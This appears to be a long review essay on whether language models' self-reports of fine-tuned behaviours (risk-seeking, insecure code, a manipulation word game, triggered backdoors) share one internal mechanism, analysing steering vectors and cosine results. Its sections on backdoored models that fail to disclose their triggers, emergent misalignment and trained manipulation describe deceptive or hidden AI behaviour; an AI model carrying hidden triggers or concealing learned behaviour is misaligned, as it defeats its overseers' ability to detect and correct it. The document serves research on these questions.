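# Domain specificity versus generality of behavior-self-report coupling in language models

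## Fine-tuned behaviors, self-reports and the competing accounts of what links them

Fine-tuning is a second, smaller round of training that adapts an already trained language model to a task or style. Behavioral self-awareness is a model's ability to describe a behavior it learned through fine-tuning, without descriptions of that behavior in the training data or examples of it in the prompt. A self-report is a model's answer to a question about its own behavior or dispositions. If the answer is accurate, a change that fine-tuning made inside the model probably shaped it. Researchers disagree about whether each kind of behavior has its own internal mechanism linking it to self-reports or all kinds share one.

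Jan Betley, Xuchan Bao and colleagues opened the subject with an experiment in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned large models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of risky decisions. A typical example showed a preference for a 50% chance of $100 over a guaranteed $50, and words like "risk" did not appear in the data, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). When asked afterwards to describe itself, the model called its approach to decisions "bold" and "risk-seeking". Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites another exchange from the same work, in which the model answered "Risk-seeking" when asked about its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries.

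The effect runs in both directions. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) reproduced the task on Google's open model Gemma 3 12B and found that models trained on the safe options report a preference for safety. This matters because a model that called itself bold whatever its training would still seem to describe itself correctly after training on the risky options.

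Betley and colleagues also studied a model trained to write insecure code. According to Quanta Magazine, the training data consisted of 6,000 programming requests, each followed by an answer with a security flaw that the text didn't mention. The model rated the security of its own code at 15 on a scale of 1 to 100, and its own alignment (how well its values match human ones) at 40 out of 100. Quanta Magazine gives no ratings from before fine-tuning, so these low ratings don't show how much the model's view of itself changed.

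The remaining setting is a conversational game called Make Me Say. The model plays a manipulator who tries to get a user to say a secret word, such as "ring" or "spring", without saying it themselves. The manipulator wins if the user says the word and cannot identify it afterwards as the target. This behavior is harder to report than a preference for gambles because the model has to name a goal that is hidden in the training dialogues.

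Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated all three settings in open models, whose internals researchers can inspect and change. To elicit self-reports, they asked the models some questions with one-word answers ("Do you write secure or insecure code?"), some answered with a number from 0 to 100, and one that required picking, from a list of ten, the word the model wants the user to say. The score is the share of answers that match the trained behavior. With full-sized adapters (a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute, explained below), the scores were 1.00 for risk-taking, 0.82 for insecure code, 0.72 for "ring" and 0.68 for "spring".

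Bozoukov and colleagues list no scores for the untrained models. Chance is one half for a choice between "secure" and "insecure" but one tenth for the word list, so the lower Make Me Say scores may be as impressive as the code score. Each setting also used a different model (Gemma 2 9B for risk, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model for code, Gemma 2 27B for the game), so the ranking deserves little weight.

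In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on insecure code or on wrong answers to trivia questions. Both kinds of data can make a model harmful well beyond the training topic, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The models rated themselves from 0 (good) to 1 (bad) on six scales, such as good versus evil and honest versus dishonest. The average self-rating rose from 0.04 before fine-tuning to 0.53 after it, then fell to 0.19 after further training on correct answers or secure code.

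### Directions inside a model

A transformer, the design behind current language models, processes text in a stack of layers. For each piece of text, it keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. This vector is called the residual stream, and in larger models it is several thousand numbers long. Because layers pass on information by adding to the residual stream, a researcher can add another vector partway through the stack and see how the output changes.

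Many of the experiments in this field fine-tune with a LoRA adapter, a small trainable update that sits on top of frozen weights. Let W be one of the model's weight matrices, with d rows and k columns, and let x be its input. The adapted layer computes

h = (W + (α/r)BA)x

where A has r rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and α is a fixed scaling number. Training changes only A and B. The number r is the adapter's rank, and it counts the independent directions the adapter can write. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000, full fine-tuning would adjust 16 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 1 adjusts 8,000.

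In a rank-1 adapter, B is a single column and A a single row, so Ax is one number and the adapter's contribution is that number times B. The input determines the size and sign of this contribution, but its direction is fixed. Bozoukov and colleagues found that a rank-1 adapter on a single layer nearly matched the full-sized ones: 1.00 for risk-taking, 0.85 for insecure code, 0.66 for "ring" and 0.56 for "spring", using the best layer for each.

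Steering with a vector changes the activations in the same way for every input, replacing the activation h with h + cv, where the researcher chooses the vector v and the strength c. Researchers can compute v from the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's, or train it directly on the fine-tuning examples. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on tasks like risk-taking often amounts to adding one such vector, which is why much of the debate is about directions in activation space.

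Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal vectors) and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For example, a made-up risk vector and code vector could be u = (3, 4) and w = (5, 0). The products sum to 15 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 15/25 = 0.6.

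Projecting w out of u removes the part of u that lies along w. For a risk vector u = (3, 4) and a code vector w = (5, 0), that part is (15/25) × (5, 0) = (3, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 4), which is orthogonal to w and has four fifths of u's length. If steering with (0, 4) still makes the model call itself risk-seeking, then the part that the risk vector shared with the code vector was not needed for that effect. The test is informative only when the two vectors overlap substantially. At a cosine of 0.1, the subtraction leaves 99.5% of the length, so the result is almost certain to stay the same.

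There are two more reasons to interpret low cosines cautiously. In a space of several thousand dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so unrelated vectors are nearly orthogonal by default. Different vectors can also have the same effect. Wang and colleagues repeatedly trained steering vectors for a task in which the model learns a hidden arithmetic function, changing only the random seed, and the resulting vectors had low cosine similarity with each other. A low cosine between a risk vector and a code vector is therefore weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than it looks, unless vectors from repeated runs within one domain (one kind of trait or behavior) are much more similar.

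### Agreement and coupling

Coupling here is the causal claim that some change inside the model shifts both a behavior and the model's self-report of it. Agreement, which is only the observation that the two match, is much easier to get.

In the GPT-4.1 experiment, Vaugrante and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.79 between measured and self-rated harmfulness across 15 models. They take this strong association as evidence of self-awareness. But fine-tuning changes many weights at once, and it could have shifted the behavior through one set of changes and the self-rating through another. There is some hint in their realigned models that the two are only loosely linked. After these models were retrained on correct trivia answers, their average measured harmfulness was still 0.43, while their self-rated harmfulness had fallen to 0.14. The gap appeared mainly in the two smaller models.

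A model's behavior can also change without its self-reports changing to match. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without five banned ingredients. Compliance rose from 4% to about 90%, but explicit reporting of the constraint, scored out of 5, fell from 0.48 to 0.16 under training on examples and to 0.07 under training by reward. Adding examples of self-description to the training did not restore it. The reward punished any mention of the banned ingredients, and the models also got worse at answering third-person questions about them, so Agarwal attributes the drop to a general suppression of those words. The low scores therefore don't show that the model was unable to connect its habit to a report, since a model that can no longer say "peanuts" will do badly on a question about whether it avoids them.

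To establish coupling, a researcher has to intervene on the model. In the risk case, this means adding a vector to the model's activations at increasing strengths, with the weights and prompt fixed, and recording how often the model picks the gamble and how often it calls itself risk-seeking. If both rates rise, and a random vector of the same length changes neither, the vector couples them.

This is close to a condition that several authors place on introspection. Comsa and Shanahan, in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), require a causal connection between the internal state and the content of the report. Lindsey calls the condition grounding, meaning that if the state had been different, the description would have changed accordingly. Accuracy alone is not enough, since a model may correctly call itself a transformer because it learned the phrase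 in training, without inspecting its own architecture.

Coupling is a weaker condition than introspection. Lindsey imagines stimulating a model to make it say "love" while someone asks what it is thinking about. The answer "I am thinking about love" would be correct and would depend on the stimulation, yet the model might not have registered anything about its own state before producing the word. A risk vector could similarly just make both risky options and risk-related words more likely. That would still be coupling, but whether it would also count as self-knowledge is a separate question.

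The link between a fine-tuned behavior and a self-report could hold or break at three points: the direction that carries the trait, the process that turns that direction into a description, and the model's readiness to give the description when asked. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) supports treating the last two separately. It interprets its results as showing that a model processes information about an internal state and then regulates whether that information reaches the answer. A model that doesn't report a trait may therefore lack the process for describing it, or may have that process but suppress the report.

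### Three accounts of the link

On the separate-links account, each domain has its own direction and its own route from behavior to self-report. Bozoukov and colleagues favor this account because they found that their risk and code vectors were nearly orthogonal and barely transferred. "Self-awareness" would then be a collective name for many small associations that fine-tuning creates or strengthens one at a time.

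According to the shared-direction account, a single direction produces accurate self-report in every domain. Earlier work found one direction that governs refusal in a chat model across a wide range of requests, so it was reasonable to look for a similar direction for self-description.

The shared-reporting account holds that trait directions differ by domain, but the model uses the same machinery to report them. Wang and colleagues propose a hypothesis that fits this account. The original model already represents concepts such as caution, existing circuits use those representations for many purposes, and fine-tuning only pushes the activations toward one of these representations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) similarly suggests that self-knowledge of trained behaviors may be related to the ability to notice a concept that a researcher has injected into the activations.

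Lindsey's results are a reason not to expect one mechanism to explain every kind of self-report. In Claude Opus 4.1, two introspective tasks were most sensitive to injections about two thirds of the way through the layers. A third task, in which the model judges whether it meant to say a word that the researchers had inserted into its response, was most sensitive only slightly past halfway. However, these tasks involve different kinds of questions about oneself, while the accounts here concern one kind of question asked about different behaviors.

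Each account makes predictions for three measurements. In the second, the researcher adds a vector from one domain and asks the model about another. For example, the researcher might add the risk vector and ask the model whether its code is secure.

| Account | Similarity of trait vectors across domains | Self-reports in a new domain after adding another domain's trait vector | Self-reports in a new domain after adding a component trained only to elicit reports |
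|---|---|---|---|
| Separate-links | Near 0 | Little change | Little change |
| Shared-direction | Clearly above 0 | More accurate | More accurate |
| Shared-reporting | Near 0 for unrelated traits | Little change | More accurate |

The separate-links and shared-reporting accounts make the same predictions in the first two columns, as a toy model shows. Suppose the risk vector is (1, 0) and the code vector is (0, 1). Suppose also that the strength of the report "I take risks" is the first coordinate times a gain, and the strength of "my code is insecure" is the second coordinate times a gain. The gains belong to different pathways under separate links, but are the same gain under shared reporting. In both cases, the cosine between the vectors is 0, and adding the risk vector leaves the second coordinate at 0, so the report about code does not change. Even a shared mechanism, if it works well,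 should report only risk when given a risk vector.

Only one experiment separates the two accounts. A component trained on risk-taking models alone, which raises the gain from 0.2 to 0.9, is attached to a model that carries the code vector. The report about insecure code also rises to 0.9 if both reports share one gain, but stays at 0.2 if each pathway has its own.

The introspection adapter of Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (*Introspection Adapters*, 2026) is the closest thing to such a component. They start from one base model and fine-tune many copies, each with a known behavior, such as posing as a car mechanic who plays down safety problems. They freeze those changes and train one more LoRA adapter across all the copies, so that each copy describes its trained behavior when asked. They then test the adapter on a model whose behavior was not included in the adapter's training.

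A positive result there would leave some questions open. The adapter has its own weights, so it might create a new reader rather than reveal one the model already had. An adapter trained on hundreds of behaviors could also have learned many separate links, some of which happen to cover a supposedly new case. How far the test behavior is from the training behaviors therefore matters as much as the success rate.

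---

*Note to the editor, not part of the section: I did not draw on S10 (Betley et al., conference copy). The researcher's note records that the tool ruled this work out, including copies found elsewhere, and asks you to confirm its use; I saw no confirmation. I told those experiments from the other pages, so the GPT-4o baselines and detailed risk results you asked for are missing. They can go in if you clear the source.*

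## How one added vector can change both a behavior and its self-report

After fine-tuning, a model may both pick more gambles and call itself risk-seeking. Wang and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B doesn't need to learn these two changes separately, because a single fixed vector added at one layer produces both. *Interim Research Report*, an earlier write-up of the risk experiments on the Alignment Forum, gives much of the detail.

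The training set had 288 multiple-choice questions. In one, the model chooses between a meme that will definitely get 100 likes and a meme that could get 1,000 likes or none, and answers with one letter. The risky option is sometimes A and sometimes B, and neither option is labeled as risky or safe. To do well, the model has to recognize the gamble rather than favor one letter.

### From an adapter to a single vector

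Wang and colleagues trained rank-64 LoRA adapters on the model's MLP blocks, which process each token (a word or piece of a word) separately. Some adapters covered every layer, and others changed one matrix in one layer. On questions about the model's own attitude to risk, single-layer adapters placed between about layers 20 and 30 did as well as the all-layer ones, and those near layer 22 did best. The single-layer adapters made the analysis much easier because training had changed only one matrix.

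To find out what the layer-22 adapter had learned, they ran text through the model and compared the block's output m with and without the adapter. At token i, the adapter's contribution is

dᵢ = mᵢ(with adapter) − mᵢ(without adapter)

They collected these differences for the last 20 tokens of a training question about a gamble and the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Nelson chasing an enemy fleet before Trafalgar. Nearly all of the 780 pairs among these 40 vectors had a cosine similarity with an absolute value close to 1. The adapter therefore wrote essentially one direction across both texts, even though its rank of 64 allows it to write 64 independent directions.

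Because these cosines are absolute values, the adapter could still push toward safety on some tokens and away from it on others. The interim report describes a similar check on about 90 tokens of a Wikipedia passage on poetry, using a model trained to choose safely. The signed cosines were close to 1 for every token except the first, so the sign didn't flip among those tokens.

If the adapter really just adds a constant, a constant should be able to replace it. Wang and colleagues extracted a unit vector u in two ways. One was to take the first principal component of 20 differences, which is the direction that accounts for most of the variation among them. The other was to scale each difference to length 1 and average. They then set the length of the steering vector v to the adapter's average push along u:

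v = cu, where c = (d₁·u + … + d₂₀·u) / 20

On the task of learning a hidden arithmetic function, vectors extracted this way matched the adapter in early layers, but their results varied more and they generalized less well overall.

The vector extracted from the model trained to choose safely also has a readable meaning. The researchers compared it with the vectors the model uses to score each possible next token. The ten closest included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering" and "reductions", words for reducing or lowering in Chinese, Kannada and Russian, and the unrelated "clarinet". The interim report lists "thrilling" and "exhilarating" at the opposite end. The evidence for this meaning is the theme the words share, since the match scores are tiny, at most 0.08 in the list from Wang and colleagues. A vector from a geography task about Tokyo had top scores of 0.06 to 0.07, but its closest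 words had no visible theme.

The researchers also trained vectors directly, without an adapter. They started from a random vector of length 1, froze the model's weights and trained only the vector on the multiple-choice questions, adding it at the last token before the answer. These vectors did at least as well as the adapters on the self-report questions. I find this more convincing than the extraction result because the same vector is added for every question.

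The frozen model alone has to find the gamble in one case and choose words for a self-description in the other.

The trained vector and the one averaged from the adapter both steer toward safety, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.5. The interim report's guess is that many directions are equivalent. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, found a similar result across 18 models. For nine behaviors, such as answering in a given language or persona, the trained vectors and the constant part of the adapters had an average cosine of 0.53. They also rotated trained vectors to test how precise the direction must be. Half of the effect survived a rotation of up to 50°, but only up to 26° when they rotated one trait's vector toward another's. Some of that difference may come from competition between the traits, since a model can't answer in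 two languages at once. Still, the results suggest that a wide range of directions can produce a trait, and that the range is narrower toward a different trait.

### A concept the model already had

Wang and colleagues' "fuzzy hypothesis" is that fine-tuning pushes activations toward a concept that the model already has and that many of its circuits use. One circuit uses the concept to compare two lotteries and another uses it to complete "my attitude to risk is", so both outputs change even though the training only rewarded the choices.

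If this is right, different traits should have different vectors because the concepts differ, whether or not the same mechanism produces their self-reports. The hypothesis therefore predicts the near-zero cosines that Bozoukov and colleagues found between risk and code vectors, so they don't count against a shared reporting mechanism.

Gröger and colleagues provide broader support for the idea that the base model already contains what the vector relies on. When they replaced each adapter's output with its average over inputs, the models kept 85% of the adapter's gain on 17 tasks and 86% on the nine behaviors. They also tested a model at different points in its pretraining. After 9 billion tokens, an adapter could make it write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, while constant vectors could do so for only 7 or 8. By 105 billion tokens, the two methods performed equally well. A constant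 vector seems to work only once pretraining has developed the ability it is meant to bring out.

But without the constant part, the adapters still kept 61% of their gain on the tasks and 33% on traits like language and persona. Gröger and colleagues didn't measure self-reports, so it is unknown which part of an adapter matters more for those.

It is also unclear how far the one-vector result extends beyond narrow training sets. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models and found a constant bias in their activations, even on the first few tokens of unrelated web text. In a model trained on risky financial advice, the bias corresponded to words like "stocks" and "investments". The paper tentatively attributes the bias to overfitting on data that share one theme, and mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training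 set mostly removed it. A set of 288 questions about gambles is also very uniform. A model that became risk-seeking through broad training might not have such a clean vector, and its self-reports might be less accurate too.

### Is there a separate awareness mechanism?

The interim report describes an experiment that tested for machinery specific to self-description. It used four sets of ten questions: questions about the model's own risk attitude, the same questions reworded to remove "you", choices between risky and safe options in a new format, and held-out questions in the training format. The experiment added the averaged layer-22 vector at each of the model's 48 layers, at a range of strengths, and measured how far the model's preference shifted between the risky and safe answers.

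All four sets responded at roughly the same layers. The awareness questions may have peaked slightly later, but so did the reworded questions and the new-format choices. The report concludes that there might be no separate "awareness mechanism".

The layer profile is fairly weak evidence for this. It shows at which layers adding the vector is effective, but the later layers could contain separate circuits for choosing and describing that both read the same vector.

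A reader commenting on *Interim Research Report* proposed another explanation, that fine-tuning may change the tendency a lot and the awareness of it a little, and that the vector may contain both changes in those proportions. Suppose v = b + 0.3s, where b affects only choices and s affects only self-descriptions. Adding v at any layer would then change both, with a smaller effect on the self-reports, which is the pattern the reader saw in the results. The person who replied said that effect sizes can't be compared between different sets of questions, only their shape across layers, but conceded that the evidence wasn't conclusive.

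The directly trained vector is hard to reconcile with the reader's proposal. Its training rewarded only correct choices, so a component that affected only self-descriptions would have received no gradient and stayed at its small initial value. The direction that changes choices must therefore have some effect on reports too. That effect could well be the weaker one, so a milder version of the proposal remains possible. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found distinct directions for moving risk behavior and self-reports in models without this fine-tuning, so the two need not always change together.

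Removing "you" from the questions made little difference, so the vector may affect all talk of risk rather than self-description in particular. The same reader found this test unconvincing because "which is better, safety or risk?" is still in effect a question about the model's preferences. A cleaner control would be to ask the steered model how much risk some other person likes to take. If that answer shifted as much, there would be little reason to call the original answer self-knowledge.

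Lindsey goes further and concludes from the vector experiments that awareness of learned tendencies comes at least partly from an introspective mechanism. But the concept hypothesis explains the same result without such a mechanism. Even Lindsey's reading wouldn't establish a shared mechanism, since Lindsey considers several narrow circuits the most prosaic explanation for the introspective abilities found in Claude models.

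### Extending the result to code and the word game

Bozoukov and colleagues repeated the extraction and the direct training for insecure code and the Make Me Say game. They started from the rank-1 adapters, each on a single layer (layer 19 for risk, layer 6 for code and layer 16 for the game). The table gives the share of self-report answers that matched the trained behavior.

| Intervention | Risk | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
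|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter, one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector extracted by principal component | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

A rank-1 adapter can add only one direction, but the amount it adds can vary with the input. That variation apparently matters little, since using an extracted constant vector instead loses at most nine points, on code, and using a trained vector loses nothing.

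These scores measure only self-reports. Bozoukov and colleagues give no matching figures for how often a steered model writes insecure code or wins the game, so in these two domains they show only that the vectors change the self-report. The trained vectors probably change the behavior too, because they were trained to reproduce the fine-tuning examples.

In the word game, a model could report the right word without representing any goal. A vector that made "ring" more likely in any context would lead the model to pick that word from the list of ten. The same vector would also help with questions that ask for a definition of the word or a film title containing it.

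### Behaviors that models learn but don't report

The clearest failure involves backdoors, which are behaviors that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks when the trigger was present and to play it safe otherwise. The model learned this with accuracy near 1.0 on new examples, but it did worse than the original model when asked whether it had a backdoor.

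Surprisingly, one constant vector was enough to produce the conditional behavior. The proposed explanation involves attention, which moves information between tokens. At each token, attention forms a query, compares it with a key from each earlier token and copies values from the tokens whose keys match. The added vector may change the final token's query so that it matches the trigger's key, and the trigger's value may happen to promote risky behavior. Without the trigger, that key would be absent. In a preliminary test, the researchers restored the original model's queries at the final token in every layer, and the trigger stopped working.

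This mechanism would also explain the missing report. If the vector changes what the model attends to, and the activations represent risk only when the trigger is present, then the model has no information about risk to draw on when a question omits the trigger. On this interpretation, self-reports depend on which concepts are active when the model is asked, and a learned rule such as "risky if triggered" may never become one of these concepts.

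The failure to report backdoors may have more ordinary explanations. Betley and colleagues had some success getting GPT-4o to report backdoors, and the interim report suggests that their success was luck or that Gemma is too small. A commenter pointed out that training a model to be safe might also teach it to deny having a backdoor, since having one sounds unsafe. A second attempt in the interim report trained the model to behave normally without the trigger, as in the original experiment. The backdoored models still reported a backdoor no more often than the untouched model, but they had also learned the behavior much less well, so the result is weak evidence either way.

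The problem also appears in models other than Gemma. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave backdoors to two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and both scored zero when asked to name their own trigger. Naming a trigger is harder than saying whether one exists, and these models are even smaller than Gemma, so model size could still be the cause.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, argue that there is no inherent reason for a behavior's direction to influence self-reports. Chat models have been trained extensively to describe themselves as helpful and harmless, and they tend to give that answer to general questions about themselves. The risk experiments partly avoided this problem by omitting the usual chat formatting. According to the interim report, the researchers omitted it because the model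 otherwise tends to say that it is a language model and has no personality. They therefore measured the coupling under conditions that favor a report.

In Agarwal's experiment with five banned recipe ingredients, self-report failed without any trigger. The trained models mostly obeyed the ban but almost never described it. This matters more than the fall in reporting scores from the untrained model's 0.48 out of 5, because that model had no ban to report and its score can only reflect guesses.

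The trained models could still answer a more concrete question. When asked which ingredients it would personally use in a dish, a trained model predicted its own recipes with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for a predictor that used only how often the model avoids each ingredient. Agarwal concludes that the model has access to the constraint and fails specifically at listing it on request. But naming ingredients for a dish is very close to writing the recipe, so the accurate answers may be another instance of the behavior more than a description of it.

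Agarwal didn't test whether the adapter amounts to a constant vector, but a general suppression of the banned words is consistent with that. A vector that pushes toward risk or away from garlic would change both what the model does and what it says, but the model can still name the concept only when the push is toward it.

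## The direct comparison of risk-taking and insecure code

Each model has its own activation space, so a risk vector from Gemma and a code vector from Qwen can't be compared. To put both traits in one space, Bozoukov and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on risky choices and on insecure code. They obtained a vector for each domain in three ways: from the column vector B of a rank-1 adapter, from the first principal component of an adapter's changes to the activations, and by training a vector directly.

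They ran three tests on these six vectors. They measured the cosine between each risk vector and each code vector, checked whether self-reports in one domain persisted after they projected out the other domain's direction, and steered the model with the vector from the other domain. They conclude that self-awareness is "non-universal and domain-localized", with independent representations for each task. The results suggest that the two traits have different vectors, but provide much less evidence about whether the model turns those vectors into self-descriptions in different ways.

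The table gives the results of the first two tests. The length column follows from the cosine, and the last two columns show the share of answers that matched the trained behavior.

| Risk vector | Code vector | Cosine | Length left after projection | Risk reports, code direction removed | Code reports, risk direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter column | Adapter column | 0.02 | 100.0% | 0.96 | 0.85 |
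| Adapter column | Principal component | −0.27 | 96.3% | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Adapter column | Trained | 0.06 | 99.8% | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Principal component | Adapter column | −0.12 | 99.3% | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Principal component | Principal component | 0.00 | 100.0% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Principal component | Trained | 0.19 | 98.2% | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Trained | Adapter column | 0.11 | 99.4% | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Trained | Principal component | −0.09 | 99.6% | 1.00 | 0.87 |
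| Trained | Trained | −0.01 | 100.0% | 1.00 | 0.87 |

### Which cosines count as near zero

Bozoukov and colleagues describe all nine cosines as near zero. One way to check this is to compare them with the cosines that unrelated vectors would have by chance. If one vector is fixed and the other is chosen at random among all directions in d dimensions, their cosine is one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of that vector's d coordinates sum to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and the cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√d. The Qwen model's residual stream has 5,120 dimensions, so the standard deviation is 0.014.

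When both vectors come from the same method, the cosines are 0.02, 0.00 and −0.01, all within one and a half standard deviations of zero. The other six cosines, from pairs that mix methods, are more than four standard deviations from zero, and the one at −0.27 is 19 away. By this standard, most of the pairs overlap.

But the standard is too strict, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, estimated that activations in Llama 3.1 8B vary appreciably in only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. If they varied equally across 60 dimensions, chance cosines would have a standard deviation of 0.13, and −0.27 would be only about two standard deviations from zero. The estimate of 60 is probably too low, because it comes from 200 prompts and so could not have exceeded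 200. The right standard deviation for Qwen is therefore probably between 0.014 and 0.13, so it is unclear whether −0.27 reflects any real overlap.

The minus sign may not mean anything either. Flipping the signs of both A and B leaves a rank-1 adapter's output unchanged, and the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. Unless the researchers oriented these vectors by their effects, only the size of the cosine is informative.

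More strangely, the four cosines in the table that involve only adapter columns and principal components are 0.02, 0.27, 0.12 and 0.00, when they should all be the same size. At its own layer, a rank-1 adapter can only add multiples of B, so the principal component of its changes should be B itself, up to sign and length.

The principal components may have come from different adapters, perhaps of higher rank, or from a later layer where the model had already transformed the adapter's contribution. Bozoukov and colleagues don't give enough detail to tell. In either case, some of the cosines would compare vectors that differ in more than their domain.

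The risk and code adapters may also be on different layers, which could make their vectors hard to compare. The best code adapter was on layer 6, but the paper gives no layer for the risk adapter on Qwen. The risk adapter on layer 19 belonged to Gemma 2 9B. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained vectors to improve mathematical reasoning, one layer at a time, and many layers gave similar gains. But when they traced an early vector's effect through the network, it was nearly orthogonal to the vectors trained at later layers. A low cosine between a layer-6 vector and a layer-20 vector would therefore be unsurprising even if both produced the same trait.

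It might be better to compare how the risk and code vectors shift the final layer's activations on the same prompts, which would remove much of the dependence on where each vector is added. In the Qwen model that Sinii and colleagues studied, vectors added at different layers caused similar average shifts in the final layer's activations, with cosines of at least 0.75, except for the vector added at the last layer.

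### How similar two vectors for the same trait would be

The most important missing baseline is the cosine between two risk vectors, or two code vectors, from repeated training runs.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose each vector v is the sum of a useful part u, which produces the trait, and a leftover part n, which does nothing. The leftover might come from the random starting point of training. Two runs on the same trait would share u but have unrelated leftovers, so their cosine would be

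s = |u|² / |v|²

Now let ρ be the cosine between the useful parts of the risk and code vectors. The cosine between the full vectors would be about

ρ × √(s_risk × s_code)

If repeated runs have a cosine of 0.5 in both domains, a measured cosine of 0.02 between the domains implies a ρ of 0.04, so the traits are nearly orthogonal. If repeated runs have a cosine of 0.05, the same 0.02 implies a ρ of 0.4, which is a substantial overlap.

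*Interim Research Report* gives the closest available figure for risk, a cosine of about 0.5 between the trained and averaged safety vectors, but this compares two methods, not two runs. Wang and colleagues found low cosines across five runs, but on the hidden arithmetic task. If trained vectors for risk and code vary as much between runs, a cosine of −0.01 between a risk vector and a code vector is weak evidence.

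Vectors averaged from many contrasting examples are more repeatable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared vectors from small samples with a reference vector from 500 pairs of examples. For most datasets, 100 pairs were enough to reach a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the reference. The small samples came from the same 500 pairs, which inflates the similarity. Even so, a comparison of risk-taking and insecure code would be much easier to interpret with vectors averaged from many pairs.

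Changing the method can matter even more than changing the run. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) steered models to mention hints planted in exam questions. Matthew Nguyen was also a joint first author of the risk–code study, but the newer paper doesn't revisit that comparison. In Gemma 3 12B, the cosines between directly trained vectors and vectors averaged from examples were at most 0.03 in absolute value, yet the two kinds of vector had similar effects.

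That result is slightly weakened because the cosines and the convincing evidence of similar effects come from different sets of questions. The cosines come from graduate-level science questions, on which the averaged vector raised mentions of the hint by 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of 9. The convincing evidence comes from a set of exam questions, on which all four methods raised mentions by 24 to 28 points.

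Venkatesh and Kurapath go further and argue that steering can never identify a unique direction for a trait. Their argument starts from a linear approximation. Adding a small vector αv changes the model's output scores by about αJv, where the matrix J records how sensitive each score is to each activation. If n is a direction with Jn = 0, then

J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

and v + n has the same effect as v. Infinitely many vectors could then produce the trait equally well.

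Their experiments used five traits, such as formality and sentiment, in two models. Two methods produced vectors for the same trait with cosines between −0.54 and 0.32, yet classifiers scored the resulting texts similarly. I don't think this shows that the vectors are interchangeable. Two vectors with a cosine of −0.54 should push sentiment in roughly opposite directions, so similar scores could mean that neither vector did much. The classifiers may also have missed a large change, because steering the Qwen model toward formality moved its raw output scores by 43.7, and adding a supposedly harmless orthogonal vector moved them by another 40.9.

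Direction also appears to matter within a layer. Sinii and colleagues trained new reasoning vectors at layers 14 and 15, constrained to be orthogonal to the originals, and neither performed as well as the original. It is probably much easier to find a different vector that works somewhat than one that works equally well.

These findings suggest putting little weight on the six cosines that compare different methods, including −0.27. The three matched comparisons are more informative, and their cosines are 0.02, 0.00 and −0.01. These look very low compared with the results of Nguyen and colleagues, who built averaged vectors for four kinds of hint at a common middle layer and found an average cosine across kinds of 0.71 to 0.88, depending on the model. The choice of layers could explain part of the gap, because the vectors in their study that did not align with others for the same behavior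 came mostly from layers 1 to 7, which include the code adapter's layer 6. The most natural interpretation is still that risk-taking and insecure code have different trait directions.

### Why the projection test could hardly fail

Projecting one vector out of another leaves √(1 − cos²) of the original length, where cos is the cosine between the two vectors. For the cosine largest in magnitude, −0.27, 96.3% of the length remains. In the other eight cases, at least 98% remains.

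Removing the component with a cosine of −0.27 turns the risk vector by about 16°. In experiments by Gröger and colleagues, two turns each halved a vector's effect, and the smaller was 26°. The removal should therefore weaken the risk vector's effect only slightly, however risk and code are related. For the removal to halve the vector's length, the cosine would need a magnitude of 0.87.

Seven of the nine risk scores are also at the maximum of 1.00, so a vector could lose some of its effect without changing the score. The test would be more sensitive at a lower steering strength, where the model reports risk-seeking about half the time.

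The small changes look like noise. One of the two drops, to 0.96, happened when the projection removed only 0.02% of the vector's length, while the largest overlap produced no drop. For code, the principal-component vector scored 0.76 in the earlier steering experiment, but between 0.83 and 0.87 after the researchers removed a risk direction. It's hard to see why removing almost nothing would improve the reports that much.

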